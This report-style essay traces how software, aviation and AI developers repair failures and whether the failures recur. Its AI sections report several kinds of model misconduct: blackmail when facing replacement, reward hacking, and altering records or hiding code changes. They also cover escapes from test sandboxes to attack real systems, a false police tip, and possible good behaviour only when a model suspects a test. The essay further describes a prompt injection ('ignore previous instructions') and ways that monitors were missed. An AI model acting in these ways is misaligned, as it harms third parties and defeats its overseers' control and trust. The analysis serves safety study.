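Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, found that the Therac-20's software contained the same editing error as the Therac-25's. Students learning to use the Therac-20 triggered it as often as three times a week, but the machine's protective circuits kept the beam off and the only result was a blown fuse. The circuits prevented harm from an error nobody knew about, which fixing a single bug could not have done. This supports the view that design ends a class of failure more than the view that regulators do. Canada's radiation regulator had asked AECL in November 1985 to make the Therac-25 stop completely after a dose fault and to add an independent check on the turntable. AECL only cut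 the number of times an operator could press "proceed" from five to three, and the regulator's request was still pending when the two Tyler patients received their fatal doses.

Regulators also knew too little about accidents with medical devices. American hospitals did not have to report them until Congress changed the law in 1990, and government auditors found that the FDA heard of fewer than 1% of the device-related deaths, injuries and malfunctions in hospitals.

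### Later radiotherapy accidents

Between August 2000 and February 2001, the National Oncology Institute in Panama gave some cancer patients twice the intended dose of radiation, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Investigation of an Accidental Exposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Panama*. The institute used a program to calculate how long to leave the beam on, allowing for metal blocks that shield healthy tissue. The program accepted at most four blocks, but doctors wanted five. Staff found they could enter several blocks as one complicated shape. If they traced the shape in a certain way, the program calculated about twice the correct time and gave no warning.

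The study *Overexposure of radiation therapy patients in Panama* found that the institute used the treatment times the program calculated for 56 patients and treated only 11 of them acceptably. Twenty-eight received serious overdoses. By September 2005, 23 of the 28 had died, at least 18 of them from the radiation. The IAEA quickly alerted other countries, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission passed the warning to American hospitals in *Information Notice 2001-08* (2001), but the notice imposed no new requirements.

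In March 2005 a computer at St Vincent's Hospital in New York crashed while a physicist was saving a treatment plan for Scott Jerome-Parks, who had tongue cancer. The saved plan lacked the instructions for the metal leaves that shape the beam. The leaves stayed wide open for three sessions, and he received about seven times the intended dose. He died in 2007. The New York Times, which reported the case in 2010, counted 621 radiotherapy errors in New York State between 2001 and 2008.

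The New York accident was a recurrence in the strict sense, because an independent check that the machine's physical settings matched the prescription would have prevented both it and the Tyler overdoses. The Panama accident was a different kind of failure, because the machine followed the treatment plan but the plan was wrong. A second calculation by hand would have revealed the error.

Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, looked back after thirty years and concluded that the industry had not learned enough. Engineers were still replacing hardware safeguards with software, and the FDA had followed through poorly after an impressive early response. Even so, the Therac-25 was far worse than the machines that followed it. Eleven machines produced six overdoses in about 20 months, or 0.3 per machine per year. At that rate, the more than 10,000 radiotherapy accelerators now in the world would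 produce over 3,000 comparable overdoses a year. Known overdoses are far fewer, although hospitals report incompletely and the Therac-25 sets a low standard for comparison.

### How airlines learn from crashes

After an airliner crashes, a government body independent of the airline and the manufacturer investigates. In the United States this is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Its staff take charge of the wreckage and flight recorders, and the manufacturer may help but doesn't write the findings. The board can only recommend changes. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), has to reply within 90 days. If the FAA finds an unsafe design, it can issue an *airworthiness directive*, a legal order to inspect or change every aircraft of a given type by a fixed date. An airline that misses the date may not fly the aircraft.

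Through airworthiness directives, a lesson from one airline's crash reaches every other operator of the same aircraft. Software has no general equivalent. When the maintainers of Log4j fixed it in 2021, nobody could forbid private companies from running the old version, which some were still downloading years later.

Pilots also report near misses. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential scheme that lets them describe their own mistakes, usually without penalty.

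Commercial flying has become much safer since the 1950s. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, passenger and cargo jets had more than 35 fatal accidents per million departures in 1959 and fewer than five by 1969. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) gives a rate of 0.09 for 2025. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) compares the last two decades and reports that the fatal accident rate fell by 60% while departures rose by 22%. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, also counts turboprops and reports one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights between 2021 and 2025.

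Both manufacturers leave out the Air India crash of June 2025, which killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet classified its cause. Including it would raise Airbus's figure for 2025 from 0.09 to 0.11. Investigation reports are often late, and AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* mentions IATA's concern that this is holding back further improvements.

### Regulation, equipment and training

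Airbus, which divides jets into four generations, attributes much of the improvement to equipment. The third generation, from 1980, introduced electronic navigation displays and systems that warn pilots of high ground ahead, and its rate of fatal crashes into terrain was 87% lower than the second's. The fourth, from 1988, uses computers to block commands likely to stall the aircraft, and its rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents is 91% lower than the third's. Airbus has a commercial interest in this comparison, since its own aircraft made 79% of fourth-generation flights in 2025. Some of the difference may also arise because newer jets fly more often for airlines with better training and maintenance.

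The newest aircraft explain only part of the fall in the fatal accident rate since 2005, when it was 0.39 per million flights. Over the past ten years, third-generation jets averaged 0.14 and fourth-generation jets, the newest, averaged 0.04. If every flight in 2025 had used a third-generation jet, the expected rate would have been about 0.14, just over a third of the 2005 rate. This comparison is rough because 2005 was a single year and some airlines were still flying older jets then, but it suggests that people learned to operate existing designs more safely, through better training, maintenance and added equipment.

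IATA's figures fit this pattern. Its member airlines, which must pass a regular safety audit, had 0.72 accidents of all kinds per million flights in 2025, compared with 1.32 for all airlines. Members and non-members fly many of the same aircraft models, but careful airlines may be more likely to join.

Terrain warning systems show why nobody can cleanly separate the effect of regulation from the effect of equipment. Don Bateman, an American engineer, developed a working system around 1970, and some airlines bought it. The FAA made it compulsory only after a TWA jet hit a mountain near Washington in December 1974, killing all 92 people on board. The device prevented crashes into terrain, the equivalent of class elimination in software, but the rule put it into the aircraft of airlines that had chosen not to buy it.

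### The 737 MAX

This system failed badly with Boeing's 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in 2017. Boeing had put larger engines on an old design, and they tended to lift the nose in some steep manoeuvres. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two sensors for measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly in normal flight. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the problem, and did not describe MCAS in their manuals. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees and did not fully understand how powerful the final version of MCAS was.

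On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing 189 people. Nine days later the FAA issued an emergency directive that gave airlines three days to add instructions to their manuals for pilots to switch off the motor that moves the horizontal part of the tail if the nose kept dropping for no reason. The FAA did not yet require any change to the software. In December its analysts estimated that without such a change the fleet would suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA still let the aircraft fly while Boeing prepared an update.

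An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. Its pilots had switched off the motor, as the directive instructed, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail by hand. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

By then the MAX had made roughly half a million flights, so its fatal crash rate was about four per million flights, close to the rate for all jets in 1969. Regulators around the world grounded it within days, and the FAA kept it grounded for 20 months. MCAS now compares both sensors, acts only once each time the nose rises too far, and cannot overpower the pilots. Pilots must also train for the failure in a simulator. According to Boeing's figures, no further MAX had been destroyed by the end of 2025.

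The first directive reminded pilots how to respond to a design fault but did not correct it. AECL had likewise relied on operators to notice problems that its software hid from them. Boeing also had a warning in 2009, when a single faulty altimeter made the automatic throttle of an older 737 cut engine power on the approach to Amsterdam, and nine people died. Comparing two sensors before letting a computer act on either would have prevented that crash and both MAX crashes. The MAX crashes therefore repeated an earlier kind of failure in one of the world's most heavily regulated industries.

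Faults like this one also get past certification because they are not programming errors in the usual sense. MCAS did what its designers intended. Leveson and Turner write that most computer-related accidents come from mistakes in deciding what the software should do, and Leveson complains that most safety standards still concentrate on whether the code meets its specification. Her example of a better system is SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which accepts only evidence that inspectors can verify and excludes estimated probabilities like AECL's. Before 1963 the Navy lost a submarine every three years on average. In the next 54 years it lost none that SUBSAFE had certified. The USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968, was not certified. Submarines improved in other ways too, and the Navy, unlike most software customers, can refuse to accept a vessel until the builder satisfies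 it.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The US government created the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022, modeled on the NTSB. Besides its report on Log4j, the board studied a group of young hackers called Lapsus$ and a 2023 intrusion in which Chinese hackers read US officials' email on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft had learned of the intrusion from a customer. The board found that the company's security culture was "inadequate and requires an overhaul" (Rosenzweig, *Quo iisti CSRB?*, 2026).

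Microsoft accepted the board's recommendations and tied part of its executives' pay to security. But in July 2025 attackers broke into hundreds of organisations through SharePoint, its document-sharing software, using flaws closely related to ones Microsoft had patched earlier that month. The board's criticism changed at least the company's stated priorities, but it did not stop Microsoft from issuing incomplete patches.

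The board had much less power than the body it was modeled on. It could not compel companies to give evidence. Its members served part-time, and some worked for companies with an interest in the findings. No regulator could turn the board's advice into binding orders for the whole industry.

In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed all the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board. SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board* quotes the official reason, "eliminating the misuse of resources". Cybersecurity Dive reports that the board was then investigating how a Chinese group called Salt Typhoon had hacked nine American telecommunications companies. The board never finished that investigation. It published three reports in three years, which are too few to show whether such a board prevents repeats.

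When Microsoft's email service, the US aviation authority and the bank JPMorgan Chase all had outages in November 2026, Rosenzweig complained that the public had only the organisations' own explanations. Congress is considering replacements for the old board. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a bill from Senator Ed Markey for a five-member board that could subpoena witnesses. It would cover hacks by AI systems that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure, including near misses, and would not assign legal fault. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a separate bipartisan proposal followed in November. Subpoena power would correct the old board's most obvious weakness, but neither proposal has become law.

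### A voluntary pledge and a European law

CISA tried persuasion first. In May 2024, 68 companies signed its Secure by Design pledge, and the number later passed 250. Signatories promised to show measurable progress within a year on seven goals, such as ending default passwords, publishing complete CVE records and making at least one class of vulnerability less common.

Many companies that signed the pledge published progress reports, but each chose its own measures and no outsider audited them. Nobody has compared the signatories with similar companies that did not sign. Fortinet was one of the first to sign, and 14 months later CISA added the SQL injection flaw in Fortinet's web firewall to its list of exploited vulnerabilities. One flaw doesn't prove that the pledge had no effect, but a company could sign it and still ship one of the best-known software mistakes without penalty. Bob Lord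 and Lauren Zabierek, two of the CISA officials who led the effort, left the agency in 2025.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act makes similar goals compulsory for most hardware and software sold in the EU. Manufacturers may not release a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities. They must set secure defaults and normally provide security updates for at least five years. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Since 11 September 2026, under the act's timetable, manufacturers have had to report exploited vulnerabilities within 24 hours. The main requirements follow on 11 December 2027, so the act's effect on flaws will not be visible for some years.

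The act is weaker than aviation law because it lets most manufacturers assess their own products and doesn't require any specific remedy, such as parameterised queries or a memory-safe language. A manufacturer could therefore comply by finding and patching flaws one at a time. Leveson warns that companies sometimes treat a standard as the limit of their duty and do less than they would have done without it. On the other hand, a detailed list of required techniques would soon be out of date.

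### Making software companies pay

Supporters of liability argue that software companies underinvest in prevention because customers bear most of the damage. Suppose a company could eliminate a class of flaws for €20 million. The flaws cost its customers €15 million a year, but the company loses only €750,000 a year in sales, or €7.5 million over ten years, so it is cheaper to keep patching. If courts also made the company pay a fifth of its customers' losses, its ten-year losses would rise to €37.5 million, and eliminating the flaws would save it money.

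After the CrowdStrike outage, Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and estimated its losses at $500 million. CrowdStrike said its contract limited its liability to a small fraction of that. Delta sued, and in May 2025 a judge in Georgia allowed most of the case to proceed, including a claim of gross negligence. If Delta wins, other software companies will have more reason to release changes in stages.

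The EU's new Product Liability Directive goes further for consumers by treating software as a product. An injured person has to prove that the software was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Makers can be liable for failing to supply security updates, and they cannot exclude this liability by contract. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products first sold after that date. Free software developed outside any commercial activity is exempt.

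It covers only death, injury, damage to property and the loss or corruption of private data. A radiotherapy overdose would qualify. Delta's losses would not, because they were purely commercial. Nor would a theft of payslips that leaves the originals intact, although data-protection law may cover that. Most of the outages and breaches that have embarrassed the software industry would therefore not be covered.

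One of opponents' three main objections is that companies afraid of lawsuits will say less about their failures. AECL, which made the Therac-25, told the Tyler hospital that it knew of no other overdoses, though it had investigated the one at Hamilton and faced a lawsuit over the one at Marietta. Leveson and Turner say that fear of liability makes the details of serious engineering mistakes hard to find. But much of their evidence came from the lawsuits, in which AECL's managers had to testify, so without the lawsuits the public would probably know less about the Therac-25.

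Another objection is that liability and certification slow repairs. A company may hesitate to issue a patch if a court could treat the patch as an admission, and attackers now exploit serious flaws within days. Lawmakers can reduce this problem. American courts generally do not accept a later repair as proof of negligence, and the NTSB's conclusions are not admissible in claims for damages. Under the EU directive, a later update does not by itself make the earlier version defective. Requiring approval before every patch would do more harm, but the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't require it.

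The remaining objection is that small developers and volunteers could not bear the risk of liability and would stop sharing their work. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found a similar effect in medicine. When American suppliers of plastics for implants suddenly faced a much higher risk of lawsuits in the early 1990s, innovation in implants that relied on those plastics fell sharply compared with other medical devices. The suppliers earned little from implants and stopped selling to the companies that made them. Maintainers of free software libraries earn even less from the companies that use their work, which is a good reason for the directive's exemption.

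Direct evidence from software is scarce. Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti found that laws requiring companies to tell people when their data has been stolen, which American states adopted at different times from 2003, reduced identity theft from data breaches by about 6% on average. Some of this modest reduction may have come from warned customers protecting themselves, but it suggests that compulsory disclosure helps somewhat even when nobody tells companies which remedy to adopt.

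## Repairs and repeats in deployed AI systems

AI companies have begun to publish accounts of their failures like Cloudflare's post-mortems, with timelines, causes and lists of repairs. The test for recurrence in older software therefore also applies to AI failures, but they meet it less often because developers often have no remedy for a whole class of failure.

### How developers repair a model

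Language models such as Anthropic's Claude and those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT consist mainly of billions of numbers, called weights, that are set automatically during training. A programmer who finds an SQL injection flaw can point to the line of code that causes it, but a developer whose chatbot flatters people usually has no such line to correct and has to choose among four indirect kinds of repair.

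*Retraining* changes the model's weights. The developer shows the model examples of better behaviour, or scores its attempts at many tasks and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The developer can also return to an earlier copy of the weights. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company threw away three days of training on one of its Mythos models in February, after the model began *reward hacking*, or earning high scores without doing the task. In April Anthropic stopped changing its training tasks for about a month and found faults in more than 10% of them.

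To see how much such faults matter, Anthropic trained a model on 80 tasks that it knew a model could cheat on. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and attacked other systems. It had behaved much less badly before that training. Correcting the tasks may therefore prevent a wider range of bad behaviour than an instance fix does. But Anthropic doesn't think cheating is the only cause of such behaviour, and its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty tasks as false alarms.

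*Instructions* are text that the developer places before the user's request. They take minutes to change, but nothing forces the model to obey them. *Filters* are separate programs, often models themselves, that read requests, answers or actions and block those that look dangerous. They miss some cases and cost money. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that its monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors.

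*Limits on access* are the only repair that works whatever the model tries to do, because a model cannot delete a file it cannot reach. As long as they hold, they come closest to eliminating a whole class of failure. The drawback is that they also block useful work, such as answering a customer's email. *Deployment corrections* (2023) recommended that developers plan in advance how to respond when a dangerous model gets past pre-release checks.

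Testing cannot show that any of these repairs has removed a behaviour completely. If a model misbehaves with probability *p* on each request, the chance that *n* independent tests reveal nothing is

(1 − p)^n

If a model fails at a rate *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. A developer who runs 10,000 tests without a failure can be reasonably confident only that the rate is below 3 in 10,000. If users send 100 million requests a day, there could still be up to 30,000 failures a day. This estimate assumes that the tests resemble real requests and that the model behaves the same way in testing and in use.

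The tests may also cover only some failures of the same kind. In one set of 2025 experiments, Claude resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of scenarios in which somebody planned to replace it. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company says it has completely removed this behaviour from newer models. A later post on Anthropic's alignment blog is more cautious, reporting substantial progress on the original tests. It also describes AI agents altering records, hiding a change to code and mislabelling a transcript. If these and the blackmail are all cases of an agent working against its user, Anthropic has repaired the best-known failure of a kind that still occurs.

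### Prompt injection and the missing parameterised query

A recruiter asks an AI system to judge whether a CV meets the requirements for a job. The candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the system to ignore its previous instructions and recommend an interview. If the system follows that line, the candidate has succeeded with a *prompt injection*, an attack in which text that a model should only read changes what it does. The example comes from David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025.

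As in SQL injection, the developer has joined trusted instructions and a stranger's text into one string. A parameterised query works only because a database can treat the two differently, whereas a language model predicts each token, a word or part of a word, from all the text so far. Developers can mark the CV as data and train the model to ignore commands inside it. But the mark is just more text in the model's input, and after training the model is less likely to follow the commands but still can.

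David C therefore thinks the comparison is dangerous, because engineers who know SQL injection will expect a complete cure. He prefers to call a model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning an assistant that outsiders can trick into using its powers for them. He advises limiting the damage with ordinary software that restricts what the model can do. One rule is that a model reading a stranger's message should have no more power than the stranger. He warns against blocking known phrases, since attackers can reword a command endlessly, as they did to get round lists of blocked characters in SQL.

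Attacks on AI systems now succeed less often in developers' own tests. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that attacks on a version of Claude that operates a web browser succeeded 23.6% of the time without special protection and 11.2% with it. In November 2025 it reported a rate of about 1% for a newer model, on a different test in which the attacker could adapt. Models have improved since then, so the best current rates are probably lower. But 1% is a poor rate against an attacker who can keep trying, because 100 attempts, if independent, would give a 63% chance of at least one success.

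Published defences also tend to look better before anyone attacks them seriously. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested 12 defences. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. Attacks that the researchers designed for each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

Repairs to AI products have resembled incomplete security patches. In 2025 the security company Radware showed that a hidden instruction in an email could make ChatGPT's research agent send private data to an outsider. OpenAI blocked the route Radware had used. In January 2026 Radware described a closely related attack that had bypassed the repair. OpenAI had already patched that one too.

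The nearest equivalent of a parameterised query is in the software around the model. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich proposed a design called CaMeL in 2025. One model receives only the user's request and writes a plan, such as "find Alice's latest message and save the attached invoice". A second model, which cannot act, extracts what the plan needs from the message. Ordinary software carries out the plan and checks where each piece of data came from before using it. Text from a stranger can still supply false information, but it cannot add a step to the plan. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. It works better for tasks that the model can plan in advance than for tasks where the next step depends on what it reads.

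Most successful prompt injections are therefore not recurrences in the strict sense, because no known remedy would have prevented them all without giving up much of the product's usefulness. But a company that lets an email summariser send messages without the user's approval has ignored an available remedy that required little sacrifice.

### The flattering version of ChatGPT

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that the model praised almost anything, including foolish business plans and decisions to stop taking medication. OpenAI changed the model's instructions two days later and then restored the previous version over about another day.

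In its post-mortem, OpenAI said it had started using customers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and that this had probably weakened the signals that kept flattery in check. The update did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update anyway.

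Researchers call this behaviour *sycophancy*. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic had found it in five leading assistants and shown that people's ratings can encourage it. Nobody knew how to eliminate it, but developers could measure it before a release. The April update therefore repeated a narrower kind of failure, releasing a model without testing for a known fault. A staged rollout can also miss such a fault. OpenAI had tried the update on some users first, but they rated the sycophantic behaviour favourably.

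OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, to block releases over behavioural problems even when the numbers looked good, and to give more weight to testers' impressions. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic answers had fallen from 14.5% to below 6% on tests designed to provoke them. Many users complained that the new model was cold. Within days, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers and made GPT-5 warmer. It said the change had not increased sycophancy. GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT until February 2026.

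The bad update never returned, but flattery persisted in models across the industry. In October 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues reported that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. People also rated the flattering answers as better and trusted them more, so a company that removes flattery may lose customers. Pessimists blame the same commercial pressure for insecure software, though in this case customers prefer the defective product.

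### Three changes to Grok's instructions

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, answers users publicly on the social network X. In February 2025 users found an instruction for it to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had made the change without approval.

On 14 May Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when asked about unrelated subjects. xAI again blamed an unauthorised change to the instructions. It promised to publish them, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

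On 7 and 8 July Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI apologised and explained that an update had reactivated old instructions for 16 hours. These included directions to match the tone of the posts Grok was answering and not to worry about offending people. The company removed the old instructions and reorganised the system.

xAI's May promise was mainly aimed at employees who acted without permission, while the July failure came from the company's own update. A broader remedy would have covered all three cases: test each change to the instructions and release it in stages. Like Cloudflare and CrowdStrike before their outages, xAI seems to have treated a file of instructions as safer than code, although changing one can alter every answer the model gives.

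Grok later failed in other ways. In November 2025 it ranked Musk above leading athletes and thinkers, which Musk blamed on users manipulating it. Around the New Year it produced sexualised pictures of real women and of children when users asked for them, and regulators in several countries opened investigations. Better control of Grok's instructions might not have prevented this, because xAI had released an image editor with inadequate filters.

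### Escapes from test environments, in the order they happened

In 2026 several developers found that models being tested had acted on real systems belonging to other organisations. Companies often learned of these incidents months later, so the order of the headlines doesn't reliably show which companies could have learned from others. The table lists the incidents by the date they happened.

| When it happened | What happened | When it became public |
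|---|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a real target | 9 September |
| From April | Three other Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations | 30 July |
| Early July | OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models | Late July |
| 18 July | Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a police website about unsolved murders | October |
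| 20 September | An OpenAI model in training reached the internet and questioned an outside chatbot | Within a week |

Meta and Google are missing from the table. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had broken into another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies. The publication dates don't show whether Meta or Google had time to learn from OpenAI.

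Up to 18 July, developers had no public example from a rival. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's disclosure then prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began that review on 23 July and stopped its cybersecurity tests the same day. The review covered 141,006 test runs and found the three incidents that had begun in April.

It missed the January attack, which Anthropic found only in August while gathering transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Had the company noticed the attack in January, it would have had about three months to correct its test environments before the next attack. Anthropic also took 81 days to report the false tip to the police. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) dates the tip to 18 July, and CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that Anthropic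 told the police on 7 October.

Most of these incidents had a remedy that researchers who study computer viruses have long used, which is to work on machines with no route to the internet. The four attacks in Anthropic's case all took place in tests built by one outside partner. A configuration error gave Claude internet access, although the prompt stated that it had none. Anthropic accepts that proper isolation would have prevented the attacks.

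The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, deliberately left internet access on during cybersecurity tests of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model exceeded the testers' authorisation in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer provides internet access by default in such tests.

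Anthropic had concentrated its best monitoring on training and on its staff's coding agents, and says this did not cover evaluations, especially those run by outsiders. OpenAI had concentrated its best monitoring on its main training runs and on models its employees used, and did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools.

### How Anthropic changed its diagnosis

On 30 July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures. Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic concluded that Claude really believed this. If that had been the whole explanation, better isolation would have been enough to fix the problem.

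Six weeks later, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic withdrew that explanation. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and varied the evidence that the systems were real. Stronger evidence made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In the actual incident, it had put a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 outside systems had installed it.

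The researchers concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and had pursued the task recklessly. Anthropic had described milder examples of both faults when it released earlier models, including a model that talked itself into fixing prices in a business simulation. The company found no single cause in how it trained the models.

The revision resembles the Therac-25 case, in which the manufacturer blamed a switch and modified it while the real fault remained. Anthropic did better, because it kept investigating after it had a plausible answer and published the correction itself. It also gave METR access to transcripts and staff. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, had already published their own reports on OpenAI's July incident, and all of this outside scrutiny was voluntary.

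Anthropic then checked which of its repairs would have stopped the three main incidents. Its new live monitors catch such behaviour reliably, and the filters on its public Claude Fable 5 model would have blocked all three. But a monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the setting as simulated. The monitor is also a language model, so it can make the same mistakes as the model it checks.

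Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, covers less serious cases, including the false tip. Claude also exploited a flaw to run commands on a server, and accessed restricted data. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic calls the practical effect minimal. It responded by removing live web access from its internal evaluations (Southern, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, 2026), which is a broader repair than correcting each case.

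### OpenAI's second escape

OpenAI's September incident is the clearest recurrence among the escapes, because it came 11 weeks after the company's own earlier failure and a month after it had announced repairs. In August OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks and begun to rebuild its research systems so that no single breach of a task or supporting service could give a model access to the internet. Staff who received an urgent alert were to pause the work unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

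On 20 September a model that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web reached the live web through a gap in the network restrictions. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later. The run continued for about two and a half hours, five times the limit OpenAI had set in August. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) adds that an automatic shutdown had failed.

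The August repairs helped. In July, staff did not treat the matter as a security incident until a day after an internal service became unstable, and by then the model had broken into another company. In September, the monitors caught the problem within minutes, when the model had only sent questions to a chatbot. Still, according to the company's report, as quoted in Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI's safety argument for the training run was based on the assumption that the model could not reach the live internet. In its analysis of the Therac-25, AECL had similarly assumed that the programming errors that mattered were absent.

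OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks at two independent layers. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes making structured, evidence-based safety arguments before training continues. It describes fully rigorous arguments as an aspiration, because AI behaves less predictably than aircraft or nuclear plants.

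OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the resulting system. Frontier models now train without a live internet connection, and teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break the barriers. A central control can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and the output also stops if the control fails. Like Cloudflare's Snapstone, these changes limit damage from faults that nobody has identified. No further escape has been announced in the past two months, but that is too short a period to test the changes.

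OpenAI isolates models during research because, it says, it cannot yet rely on their good behaviour alone to prevent harm. Isolation is the remedy that comes closest to eliminating this kind of failure, but most of it has to end when people start using the model. The versions employees use can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code, so OpenAI then depends more on training, filters and monitoring. Public release adds far more users, some of whom want the model to do harm.

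### Whether the newer models behave better

Anthropic rebuilt parts of its incidents as a simulation and tested several models in it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had also placed models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and the later Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

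A 92% fall in a few months would be an excellent result for any class of software failure. Anthropic also has some evidence of what caused the fall, since adding training tasks designed to teach good behaviour reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. It now tests models on exercises like the ones that went wrong. Previously, it had never tested them on an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was a simulation or real, and it expects other gaps remain.

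However, Mythos 5.2 voices suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models. In separate tests by the UK AI Security Institute, an early version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test could show a large improvement in test results without behaving better in real use. If Mythos 5.2 misbehaved in 39% of the scenarios where it suspected nothing, and never in the others, it would need to be suspicious in only 92% of scenarios to score 3.1%.

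There is no evidence that Mythos 5.2 does this, and suspicion can also have the opposite effect. In Anthropic's simulation, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. They might have held back on a real network, as the research model in one of the original incidents eventually did. However, Mythos 5 used the same reasoning on the real internet and did real damage. A simulated test therefore cannot measure precisely how much safer the newer models are in use, though a reduction this large probably reflects some real improvement.

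### What AI incident databases record

Data for measuring recurrence across the whole AI industry are more limited than what CVE provides. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, collects reports of harm and near-harm, mostly from the news. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in the database for 2024, 56% more than in 2023. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor that automatically gathers incidents from news reports.

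These collections can show that a kind of failure has happened before. A developer planning a chatbot that gives medical advice can look up earlier cases, and a company that doesn't can hardly claim it had no way of knowing the risk. The collections are much weaker evidence of trends. The number of recorded incidents rises with the number of users and with journalists' interest, and nobody publishes comparable figures on how much the systems are used. Most entries describe the harm without establishing its technical cause, so a reader often cannot tell whether the same fix would have prevented two similar cases.

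The databases also omit incidents that companies have not noticed or disclosed. A count made in early August 2026 would have left out Claude's January attack and the false police tip. Anthropic searched about 481 million of its own transcripts, which no outside database can do, to be reasonably sure it had found every serious case.

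## Whether software's history supports making AI safe by learning from deployment

Iterative deployment depends on finding failures and several other things that software companies have managed only sometimes. OpenAI has publicly defended the policy for years, and its statements show the assumptions behind it.

### OpenAI's argument and its revisions

OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) appeared three weeks after the release of GPT-4. The company had spent more than six months making that model safer, but wrote that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". It said it could not predict every way people would use or abuse a model, so it would release each one gradually to a growing group, watch for misuse through its own service, and correct what it found. It also said gradual release would give society time to adjust.

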